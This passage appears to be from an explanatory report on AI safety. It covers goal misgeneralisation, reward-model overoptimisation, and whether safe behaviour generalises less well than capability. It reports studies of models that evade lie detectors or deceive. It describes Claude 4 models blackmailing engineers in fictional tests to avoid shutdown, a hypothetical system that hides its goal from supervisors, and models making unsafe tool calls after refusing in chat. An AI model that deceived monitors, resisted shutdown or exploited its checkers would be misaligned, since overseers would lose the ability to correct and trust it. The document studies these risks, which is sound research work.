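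These criticisms do not overturn the basic finding, because the matched controls in the larger benchmark rule out several simpler explanations. But they weaken any general claim about how common or severe the effect is, and they make a single percentage from eight questions look like poor evidence in either direction.

### Too little generalisation and too much

Emergent misalignment is closer to an excess of generalisation than a shortage. The developers wanted to change how the model writes code, and the change spread to its advice about money and the future of humanity. In Tempe, the software generalised too little. It could predict the path of a pedestrian it had consistently recognised, but not that of a woman whose label it kept changing. CoinRun combines the two problems, because the agent kept its habit of running right in levels where this was no longer useful but did not carry over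 the connection between the coin and the reward.

Making systems generalise more widely is therefore not enough. If a model drew no conclusions beyond its examples, training it on insecure code would do little harm, but training it on careful answers to a few thousand requests would not much improve its behaviour elsewhere. Developers rely on good behaviour spreading beyond the examples that demonstrate it, and they need only the behaviour people intended to spread. Predicting what will spread is hard even for ordinary traits, as a later section explains.

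### Whether "misgeneralisation" explains anything

A concept that covers a car crash, a game and a model that recommends violence may, like Plaut's argument about distribution shift, be too broad to explain any of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* concedes part of this point. Its framework allows for training to produce either the intended goal or another that fits the same data, but it cannot predict which.

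However, the concept excludes failures in which the system's behaviour in the new situation would still score highly on the training reward. The cleaning robot that disables its own camera scores highly because it was rewarded for seeing no mess. Its designers wrote the wrong objective, and better generalisation from it would not have helped. By contrast, the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores zero, so the reward was adequate and the agent learned the wrong thing from it.

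Applying this test requires knowing what training rewarded, which is not always clear. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered a question about shoplifting with detailed tips. It may have misgeneralised because its training contained few harmful questions and so consistently rewarded informative answers. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred the tips, in which case the model did what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization* does not settle which explanation is correct.

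Anthropic's result on cheating involves both a faulty reward and unwanted generalisation. The reward was faulty because cheating scored well. Learning to cheat also led to broader misbehaviour, which needs an explanation in terms of generalisation. Separating the two faults is useful in practice because a developer could stop the cheating by fixing the tasks without learning why it led to other misbehaviour.

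Strategic deception is a harder case for the concept. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes two hypothetical, highly capable systems. One does its task as intended. The other has a different goal but behaves just as well throughout training because it knows that people would shut it down if it behaved badly. If the deceptive system later acts against people when it is no longer supervised, both its understanding of the situation and its goal have carried over intact, so nothing has misgeneralised from the system's side.

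Plaut's question, whether good behaviour continues without supervision, still describes the failure correctly. Unlike a CoinRun agent, however, a deceptive system would try to recognise when it was being tested for this. Developers who treated the two cases as the same problem might add more varied supervised examples. That helped in CoinRun, but a deceptive system would behave well on the added examples too.

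In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate the cases by what the system knows. They call it a mistake if an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, and misalignment if the system knows it is causing harm its developers did not intend. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to deal with most mistakes. For misalignment, they also want to treat the system as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. They deliberately define knowledge broadly, including even biases that a system has learned as a kind of instinct, so some cases will be hard to classify.

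Misgeneralisation could still explain how a deceptive system acquired its goal. If the intended goal and another one fitted the training data equally well, the system may have learned the wrong one before it could deceive anyone. It could also have learned to deceive because its reward favoured answers that merely looked good, in which case the cause was a flawed reward rather than misgeneralisation. Either way, once such a system can tell whether people are watching, making it better at handling unfamiliar situations would not make it safe.

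## Learned systems used to train or check other systems

Developers cannot read every answer a model gives in training or watch everything it does in use, so they leave much of the judging to other models. A reward model scores answers in place of a person, and a monitor checks for signs of lying or misconduct. Reward models and monitors also learn from examples, and they can fail on inputs unlike those examples.

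In an unfamiliar situation, the main model may misbehave, and the helper may also misjudge what it does. If the helper supplies the training signal, its mistakes also shape the main model. For example, if a reward model overrates flattery, training the main model on its scores will produce a model that flatters.

### How scores stop tracking what people want

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices and gives a score $\hat r(x,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a request $x$. The main model is then trained to produce answers with higher scores.

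At first the reward model's scores are a good guide, because the main model's answers resemble the ones people compared. But training favours any answer that scores highly, whether it is good or the reward model overrates it. As training continues, the answers become less like any that people judged, and the scores become less reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If the longer answer was always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher in every case. The main model's answers then keep getting longer after extra length has stopped helping.

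A reward model that is right about 95% of randomly chosen answers may still be a poor guide if training leads the main model to produce answers like the other 5%. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) note in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* that a reward model used for training must therefore generalise well in the worst case, not only on average.

### The measured curve

Measuring this effect with people would have taken a very large number of judgements. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead treated the preferences of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

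They measured how far the language model $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$ by

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, is large when the model often gives answers that it would rarely have given before. The team tested reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-$n$, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The gold scores followed

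$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the initial benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation erodes it. Both constants differ between the two methods. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

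Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall in true quality. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, true quality still rises with the score, on average by half as much. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's failures on out-of-distribution answers. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which they interpret as greater robustness.

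Some later training methods learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the standard and found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, so overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

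$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, letting the model move further brings little real benefit and risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps only slowly because of the logarithm. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling it would require raising $M$ to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a formula with $\log M$ instead of $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

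The theory also assumes that comparisons carry no information about answers that nobody compared. A reward model that generalised well could in principle beat the limit, but the reward models in the experiments still improved slowly. Neither this study nor the 2022 one used human judgements as the standard, so both leave out the further error that arises because people sometimes prefer the wrong answer.

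### Which safety proposals depend on helpers

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most proposals for aligning advanced AI rely on helper models and will fail if the main system exploits them. They worried more about a fragile helper than a fragile main system, because the helper's errors can affect whether the main system is aligned. They graded five groups of proposals by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper's errors.

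| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplified imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

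These grades are judgements, not measurements. Training on a helper's scores strengthens whatever raises them, so an incentive here does not require intention. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone, gets the same grades as ordinary reward models because the helper still provides the training signal.

Amplified imitation starts with a model that imitates people, lets it consult copies of itself on harder questions, and then trains a new model to imitate the result. The model would have a lot of information about its copies' weaknesses, but also an incentive to avoid asking them questions they are likely to get wrong. However, a serious error by one copy could spread to every answer that relied on it.

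Tools used only for auditing are less exposed than those used in training, because the main model is not rewarded for passing the audit. But developers are unlikely to scrap an expensive model after one failed check. They will probably adjust it and test it again, which gives the tool more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the tool passes a faulty model 5% of the time and every new version is still faulty. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A model that recognises when it is being tested would make the audit even less reliable.

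### Why imitation is less exposed

Imitation and reinforcement learning average over different answers. In the usual form of imitation, training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{people}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)],$$

while reinforcement learning on a reward model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)].$$

A model trained by imitation learns from a fixed set of answers that people wrote. No reward model is involved, so training does not reward it for strange answers that a reward model would overrate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so it can raise its average reward by giving more of the answers that the reward model overrates.

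The closest equivalent for a system trained by imitation is overfitting its examples, which Gleave and colleagues consider relatively harmless. But imitation limits a system to roughly human performance, and the system is only as safe as the examples it learns from. The GPT-4o model that developed emergent misalignment, for instance, was trained to imitate insecure code.

Developers often start with imitation and then use reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence, which keeps the model closer to the answers it began with. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited the damage but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

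### How reward models generalise

People can check a grocery list more easily than a plan for safety research. Developers may therefore train a reward model on answers that people can judge reliably and hope that it also scores answers correctly when they are harder to judge. Clymer and colleagues tested this on 69 distribution shifts, using tasks with known answers. The largest model they tested was the openly available LLaMA-30B, from 2023.

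Reward models often still judged answers well after a large change of subject. One trained to judge Python programs chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other shifts were designed to test what the reward models had learned. In one, the instruction told the responder not to do something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer that disobeyed.

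The reward models seemed to favour answers that resembled ordinary internet text over answers that followed the instruction. On average, LLaMA-30B was right on 66% of the new examples, but it agreed 70% of the time with a rule that picked the answer to which the model had assigned a higher probability before its reward training. Because most good answers are also fairly predictable, a reward model could do well on the easier tests by favouring either kind of answer. Larger models did better on changes of subject and difficulty, but on average did no better on the shifts designed to expose such mistakes.

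The team collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and compared seven ways of adapting the model. Standard fine-tuning was the most accurate on familiar data, at 94%, but methods that drew more directly on the model's internal representations generalised better. Even the best of them was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. The models are old, so these figures don't describe current reward models, but the study shows that success on a very different subject is weak evidence that a helper has learned the intended standard.

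### Lie detectors

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied a lie detector that decides which answers need closer review. The detector is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An expensive, reliable reviewer judges the answers it flags, and a cheap reviewer judges the rest. The reviewers' choices train a reward model, which then trains the main model. The researchers simulated both reviewers so that a lie beat the truth about 73% of the time if the detector missed it and 12% of the time if the detector flagged it.

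With the detector set to catch 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of the trained model's answers at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. This trend is encouraging because a larger model might have learned to exploit the cheap reviewer's mistakes more effectively. But 14% is still high, because if the model's lies had resembled those in the training data, the detector would have missed only about 1% of them, and undetected lies could have made up no more than about 1% of its answers. Training therefore seems to have shifted the model towards lies that the detector misses.

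*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, an earlier FAR.AI study, found that this kind of training made some models honest, while others evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough.

The detector also needed training data that matched the new material. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained on the same kind of data as the main task wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. With those detectors, the expensive reviewer would have to check at least 4,300 of every 10,000 honest Qwen answers, instead of 190.

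The transferred detectors did not miss more lies in this comparison because it fixed the share of lies they caught on the new material. A developer with no labelled lies from that material could not set the detector this way, so it might miss lies as well as raise false alarms.

Labelled lies for training a detector may be hardest to get from the models where detection matters most, because developers will have no examples from a model that has learned to deceive without their noticing. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 comparison of lie detectors, reports that detection improved with model capability when researchers prompted models to lie. On models that researchers had trained to lie, however, the median balanced accuracy of detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

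### Retraining, separating and combining helpers

Developers can update these learned systems as the main model changes. For example, they can collect new judgements of the main model's latest answers and retrain the reward model before those answers differ too much from its training data. The reward model then has to be accurate only for answers like the current ones. If the main model starts to benefit from an error in the reward model, people mark the resulting answers down, and retraining on those judgements corrects the error. On this view, the reward model's poor generalisation makes training less efficient but not necessarily dangerous.

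The formula from 2022 gives this reply some support. If developers divide a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and retrain the reward model for each, the predicted gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

This is $k$ times the gain from a single round of length $d/k$, so each round repeats the early part of the curve, where the scores are more reliable. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to $d$. Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds. Retraining also does not reduce the losses caused by noise.

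Retraining also relies on people recognising bad answers. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it was grasping a ball. More feedback from people who could not see the difference would have rewarded the same behaviour. This problem is worst on work that people can't judge unaided, which is also where developers most need helper models. A main model may also exploit an error faster than people can correct it. It is also unclear whether later corrections undo everything the model learned before them, since Anthropic found that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to broader misbehaviour.

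Keeping a checker separate from training reduces the optimisation pressure on it, but a reward model cannot be kept separate because its purpose is to guide training. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly separated a lie detector from training by using it only to decide who reviewed each answer, but its mistakes still affected the main model through the reviewers' choices.

Combining helpers works best when they make different mistakes. If three monitors each miss 10% of bad answers independently, only 0.1% get past all three, but if they all miss the same answers, 10% still do. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Using different methods, such as behavioural tests alongside inspection of internal activity, should make shared mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out, especially if the helpers learned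 from similar examples.

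## Whether safe behaviour carries over less well than ability

The CoinRun agent was still skilled in new levels but did not pursue the aim its designers intended. Researchers disagree about whether more advanced systems will tend to fail in the same way. Some expect ability to carry over to new situations better than safe behaviour, while others expect the reverse. The dispute began with analogies and thought experiments, but in 2026 researchers added a theorem and several experiments.

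### The argument that ability goes further

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, because the same logic underlies them all. He compared general ability to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But he argued that a system could use that ability for almost any aim, and that nothing comparable pulls its aims towards the ones people intended.

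*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from the company Goodfire AI, illustrates the difference. Suppose flawed data teach a model that the answers to logarithm problems almost always start with 2. If the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation will go wrong, and the model can look for the error and correct it. If other flawed data teach the model to value making people dependent on it, the model may notice this desire, but no calculation fails because of it, and whether the model tries to change the desire depends on what else it values.

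The essay also argues that mistakes do less harm in training for ability than in training for safe behaviour. A model accidentally trained on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data will still learn something useful, but a model trained with raters who prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones may learn the wrong values. Because the raters' mistake occurs during training, the resulting problem is not purely a failure to generalise.

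Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection gave people desires for food and sex because, in their original surroundings, those desires led them to leave more descendants. When people became able to understand reproduction and plan for it, they invented condoms instead of making it their overriding goal. Soares expects something similar from AI at what he calls the "sharp left turn", when a system begins to work well in fields far beyond its training. The system might then stop being willing to let people switch it off, partly because a capable system would infer that it can't achieve its aims once it is off.

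Soares himself acknowledges that current models provide little evidence about this prediction. He does not count good answers to moral questions against it, because a system can give such answers without being motivated by them. He admits that sceptics may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass certain levels of ability without such a turn, but he does not say which levels.

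### The argument that values go further

Millidge (2024) points out in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns about them in the same training that teaches it everything else. Millidge adds that a system unsure whether an outcome is good can simply assume that it is bad. There is no equally simple rule for acting effectively when unsure.

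Millidge also points out that reward models are often small additions to a much larger model, which suggests that judging is the easier part. But the experiments on overoptimisation show that a reward model can score ordinary answers accurately and still mislead a system trained on its scores. He accepts that reward models may have such weak points, especially when the system optimising against them is much more powerful. His rule for uncertain cases helps only if the system recognises that it is unsure.

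A system can know what people value without acting on it, so even perfect judgement would not settle the dispute. Soares's example depends on this difference, because people who understand natural selection still use contraception. Millidge makes a good case that advanced systems will understand human values, but says he does not fully understand how to instil those values in an agent.

### How much the system learns on its own

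Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, tried to reconcile the two positions in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He agrees that people can have preferences about things they do not know how to do. For example, he is against making a super-plague, though he does not know how to make one. An AI that learned such preferences could apply them to things it cannot yet do and ask people about unclear cases. This is most plausible while people supervise it closely and can say what they think of each new option.

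Soares's argument is stronger for a system that learns without supervision. Byrnes describes a cycle of proposing ideas, keeping the ones that hold up and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would learn more mathematics this way without new data. An AI that could do this in every field would keep discovering new options and ways of thinking, and so would create its own distribution shift. Experiments and logic would still expose its false beliefs, but nothing equivalent would reveal that its aims had drifted from what people wanted.

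Byrnes considers evolution a poor analogy for AI training. He instead imagines a designer who gave early humans their drives, tested them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago and came back today. She would find that people still like sweet food, but ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control would surprise her. In Byrnes's summary, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace reply that she should be fairly satisfied, since people still have children and have not died out. He answers that this depends on what she originally wanted, which the story leaves open. His argument needs only her surprise, because the developers of a very autonomous AI might be just as surprised and like the result much less.

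Developers can do things that the designer could not, such as inspect a system's internal activity and supervise it as it works. Byrnes still leans towards pessimism, mainly because he expects people eventually to build systems that run the whole cycle without human involvement. In 2025, he thought that no publicly available model did so to any significant degree. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are not a clear counterexample, because a proof can be checked step by step. Byrnes is more concerned with fields such as law and philosophy, where a system would have to judge for itself whether an idea made sense.

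### Why safe actions can be harder to learn

Researchers can already test a narrower claim, that an agent trained to do some tasks safely will also do new tasks safely. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of teacher. A safe teacher does each task while avoiding forbidden situations or coping with disturbances, and an unsafe teacher just does the task. An agent learns to imitate one of these teachers on some tasks, and is then tested on other tasks to measure how far its actions differ from that teacher's.

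One hypothesis is that safe actions are harder to predict because they change more sharply from task to task. For example, if a drone's destination moves a metre to the left, the drone only needs to steer slightly further left in open air. But if a tower stands in the way, it may have to fly round the other side.

The Lipschitz constant measures this sharpness. If $Q$ describes a task and $K(Q)$ is the right way to control the system for that task, then

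$$\mathrm{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\neq Q_2}\frac{\|K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1-Q_2\|},$$

where the double bars measure the size of a difference. With a constant of 3, changing the task by 0.1 changes the right answer by at most 0.3.

When the right answer changes more sharply from task to task, training examples need to be closer together. If the nearest training task is at a distance $\delta$ from the new one, the right answers for the two tasks may differ by up to $\mathrm{Lip}(K)\times\delta$. If $\mathrm{Lip}(K)$ is ten times larger, developers need training tasks ten times closer together to get the same guarantee. That takes about 100 times as many examples if tasks can vary in two ways, and about 1,000 times as many if they can vary in three.

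### The theorem

The theorem concerns linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. A system's state $x_t$, such as how far a machine is from its intended position and speed, changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance. Each step costs $x_t^{\top}Qx_t+u_t^{\top}Ru_t$. The matrix $Q$ determines how much each kind of deviation matters, and this is what changes from task to task. $R$ is the cost of acting and stays fixed. The controllers have the form $u_t=K(Q)x_t$. The unsafe one, $K_{\text{unsafe}}$, minimises the expected cost when disturbances are random. The safe one, $K_{\text{safe}}$, minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size, which engineers call $H_\infty$-robustness.

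Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\;\geq\;\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

Here $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which the state's size can be multiplied in one step without any action, $\|B\|$ measures how strongly actions can affect the state, and $\|R^{-1}\|$ is large if some action carries a small penalty. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the directions in which $A$ and $B$ are strongest match the direction in which actions are penalised least.

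The proof has three conditions. $\|A\|$ must be far enough below 1 that the system settles quickly on its own. $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric, and all four matrices must commute with one another, so that the problem splits into separate one-dimensional ones. Finally, $A$ and $D$ must both have some effect in a direction that determines $\alpha$.

If $\|B\|=0.5$, $\|R^{-1}\|=1$ and $\alpha=0.9$, the multiplier in the theorem is $0.243/\|A\|$. For $\|A\|=0.05$ it is about 4.9, so the safe relation is at least that many times as sharp. For $\|A\|=0.3$ it is 0.81, so the theorem does not guarantee that the safe relation is sharper. In simulations, however, the estimated constant was consistently higher for safe control, even in randomly generated systems that did not meet the theorem's conditions.

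The multiplier can become arbitrarily large only as $\|A\|$ approaches zero. A system with a tiny $\|A\|$ settles almost immediately and needs little control, so the unsafe controller hardly depends on the task. The theorem therefore shows that safe control can be far more sensitive to the task than ordinary control is when the system is very easy to control, but not that the sensitivity of safe control itself becomes arbitrarily large.

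### The three experiments

The researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the teachers. In the linear system, a network learned from 800 tasks and was tested on 200 new ones. In the second experiment, a network flew a small simulated four-rotor drone to 30 training targets and 10 new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another coped with forces of up to 20% of the drone's weight.

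The third experiment used LLaMA-3.2-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, to create and update records in customer relationship management (CRM) software. The model learned to imitate GPT-5.2 on 24 kinds of task and was then tested on six new ones. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as telling the user before saving personal data and warning about phone numbers that did not have ten digits.

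| Setting | Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoiding forbidden areas | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, coping with disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| CRM agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| CRM agent | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

For the linear system and the quadcopter, an error of 100 means that the squared difference from the teacher's action averaged 1% of that action's squared size. The CRM figures are classification errors, so they cannot be compared with the others.

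In every setting, the agents imitated both kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks but imitated the safe teacher less well on new ones. The difference was about 120-fold in the linear system, six- to eightfold for the quadcopter and 1.5-fold for the CRM agent. The effect was weakest in the CRM setting, which is the most like current AI products and had only six new tasks.

Poor training does not explain why the safe controllers carried over less well. In another version of the linear experiment, a network learned the controllers directly instead of from sample actions. It fitted the safe controllers more closely than the unsafe ones on the training tasks, with an error of 1.2 against 13.2. On new tasks, the error rose to 1,266 for the safe controllers but only 14.2 for the unsafe ones.

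The measure has limits, because an agent can differ from the safe teacher without causing an accident. A drone might leave the teacher's path and still avoid every forbidden cube. The agents also learned only by imitation, and the CRM agent had to infer the seven rules from the examples. Companies usually give their agents written instructions, and a larger model might easily apply a rule about phone numbers to a new form.

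The result also depends on what counts as safety. An agent that refused every task would generalise perfectly, because its answer would never change and its Lipschitz constant would be zero. The difficulty arises when an agent must do the task and the safe way to do it depends on the details. Other requirements that depend on the details might be just as hard to learn, so the cause may be complexity in general rather than something peculiar to safety.

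These agents lacked the ability to work out what the safe teacher would do, and they had no hidden aims. The experiments therefore support Soares's conclusion that safety can lag behind other skills, but not his explanation of why. They also don't contradict Millidge's main point, since recognising that a drone has hit a tower is still much easier than steering round it.

### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

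Language models learn much of their caution in conversation, but developers increasingly let them act through tools, such as software for sending payments or opening patient records. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carry over from chat to tool use. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and versions for a model with tools. They counted how often a model that had refused in chat made an unsafe tool call, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval.

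| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | The same, neutral instructions | The same, safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The third column combines results from neutral instructions, instructions with safety reminders and instructions that encouraged tool use. The reminders reduced the problem in every model but did not remove it. Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look, because it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

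The team also looked for a cause inside the models and found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of those cases, the model stopped using the tool instead of using it safely.

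These are fairly small or old open models, but *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found much weaker refusal with tools in leading models too. It also criticises a related study for lacking a test where a model can see the tools but must answer in words. Gupta and colleagues also left this test out, and their tool requests named specific tools while their chat requests did not. The weaker refusal could therefore be due to the presence of tools, the chance to act or the change of wording.

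Training on conversation can still change what a model does with tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. Harmful tool use fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B when tested on 296 new kinds of harmful behaviour. The method did not work cleanly on every model, and the researchers ran each training only once.

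Anthropic has investigated the same problem in its own models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that, at the time, consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. That training had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat, but it was not enough when the models worked as agents.

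Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations like those in three tests reduced its average rate of misconduct on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

Training on conversations in which the model gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well, although they contained no tool use and about a twenty-eighth as much text as the large set of test-like examples. The resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

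This is the best evidence here that good conduct can carry over from conversation to action, but it does not show how far it carries over. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail tests. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In summer 2026, Anthropic reported concerning behaviour in new simulations, despite the progress on the original blackmail tests. The researchers were looking for failures, so their findings do not show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

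### Which kinds of safety lag behind

The evidence that safe behaviour carries over less well than ability is clearest when safe behaviour depends on the details of a task. Slutzky and colleagues found that it lagged behind ability in all three of their settings, though the gap was modest for the language model and nobody has repeated the comparison with a large language model. Refusals also carry over less well than ability when models move from chat to tools. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, models could use the tools well enough to do what they had refused to help with in conversation. But this gap varies greatly between models, and Anthropic's results suggest that better training can remove much of it.

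Millidge's position is stronger for recognising harm than for avoiding it. A model that refuses a request in chat but then carries it out with a tool can probably still recognise that the request is harmful. Developers could therefore have a model assess an action in words before taking it, but this would help only if the assessment controlled what the model did next.

None of these experiments tests the systems that Soares and Byrnes worry about most, which would keep learning for long periods without supervision. An agent that forgets to warn a user about a phone number has not changed its aims. If an agent stops blackmailing people in a short test, its aims might still change over years of making discoveries on its own.

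## Whether greater capability makes the fragility more dangerous

People have good reason to use a more reliable system more often and to check it less, so its failures can do more harm in total even as they become rarer. A rough formula for the harm to expect in a year is

$$H=N\times u\times f\times D.$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions the system makes without supervision, $u$ is the share that arise in unfamiliar situations, $f$ is the chance of failure in such a situation, and $D$ is the average damage per failure.

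### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company's agents make 1 million unsupervised decisions a year. One in 100 arises in an unfamiliar situation, where the agents fail 10% of the time at an average cost of £1,000. That makes 1,000 failures and £1 million of damage a year. The company then adopts a better model, which fails only 1% of the time in such situations, and lets it make 100 million decisions a year. With the other figures unchanged, that makes 10,000 failures and £10 million of damage. Total harm rises tenfold despite the lower failure rate, because the model makes a hundred times as many unsupervised decisions.

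Harm would have fallen if use had grown less than tenfold. The extra 99 million decisions may also be worth far more to the company than £10 million. The other two factors can also change. Broader training lowers $u$, but using agents for new kinds of work raises it, and $D$ rises if the company trusts a better model with more valuable jobs.

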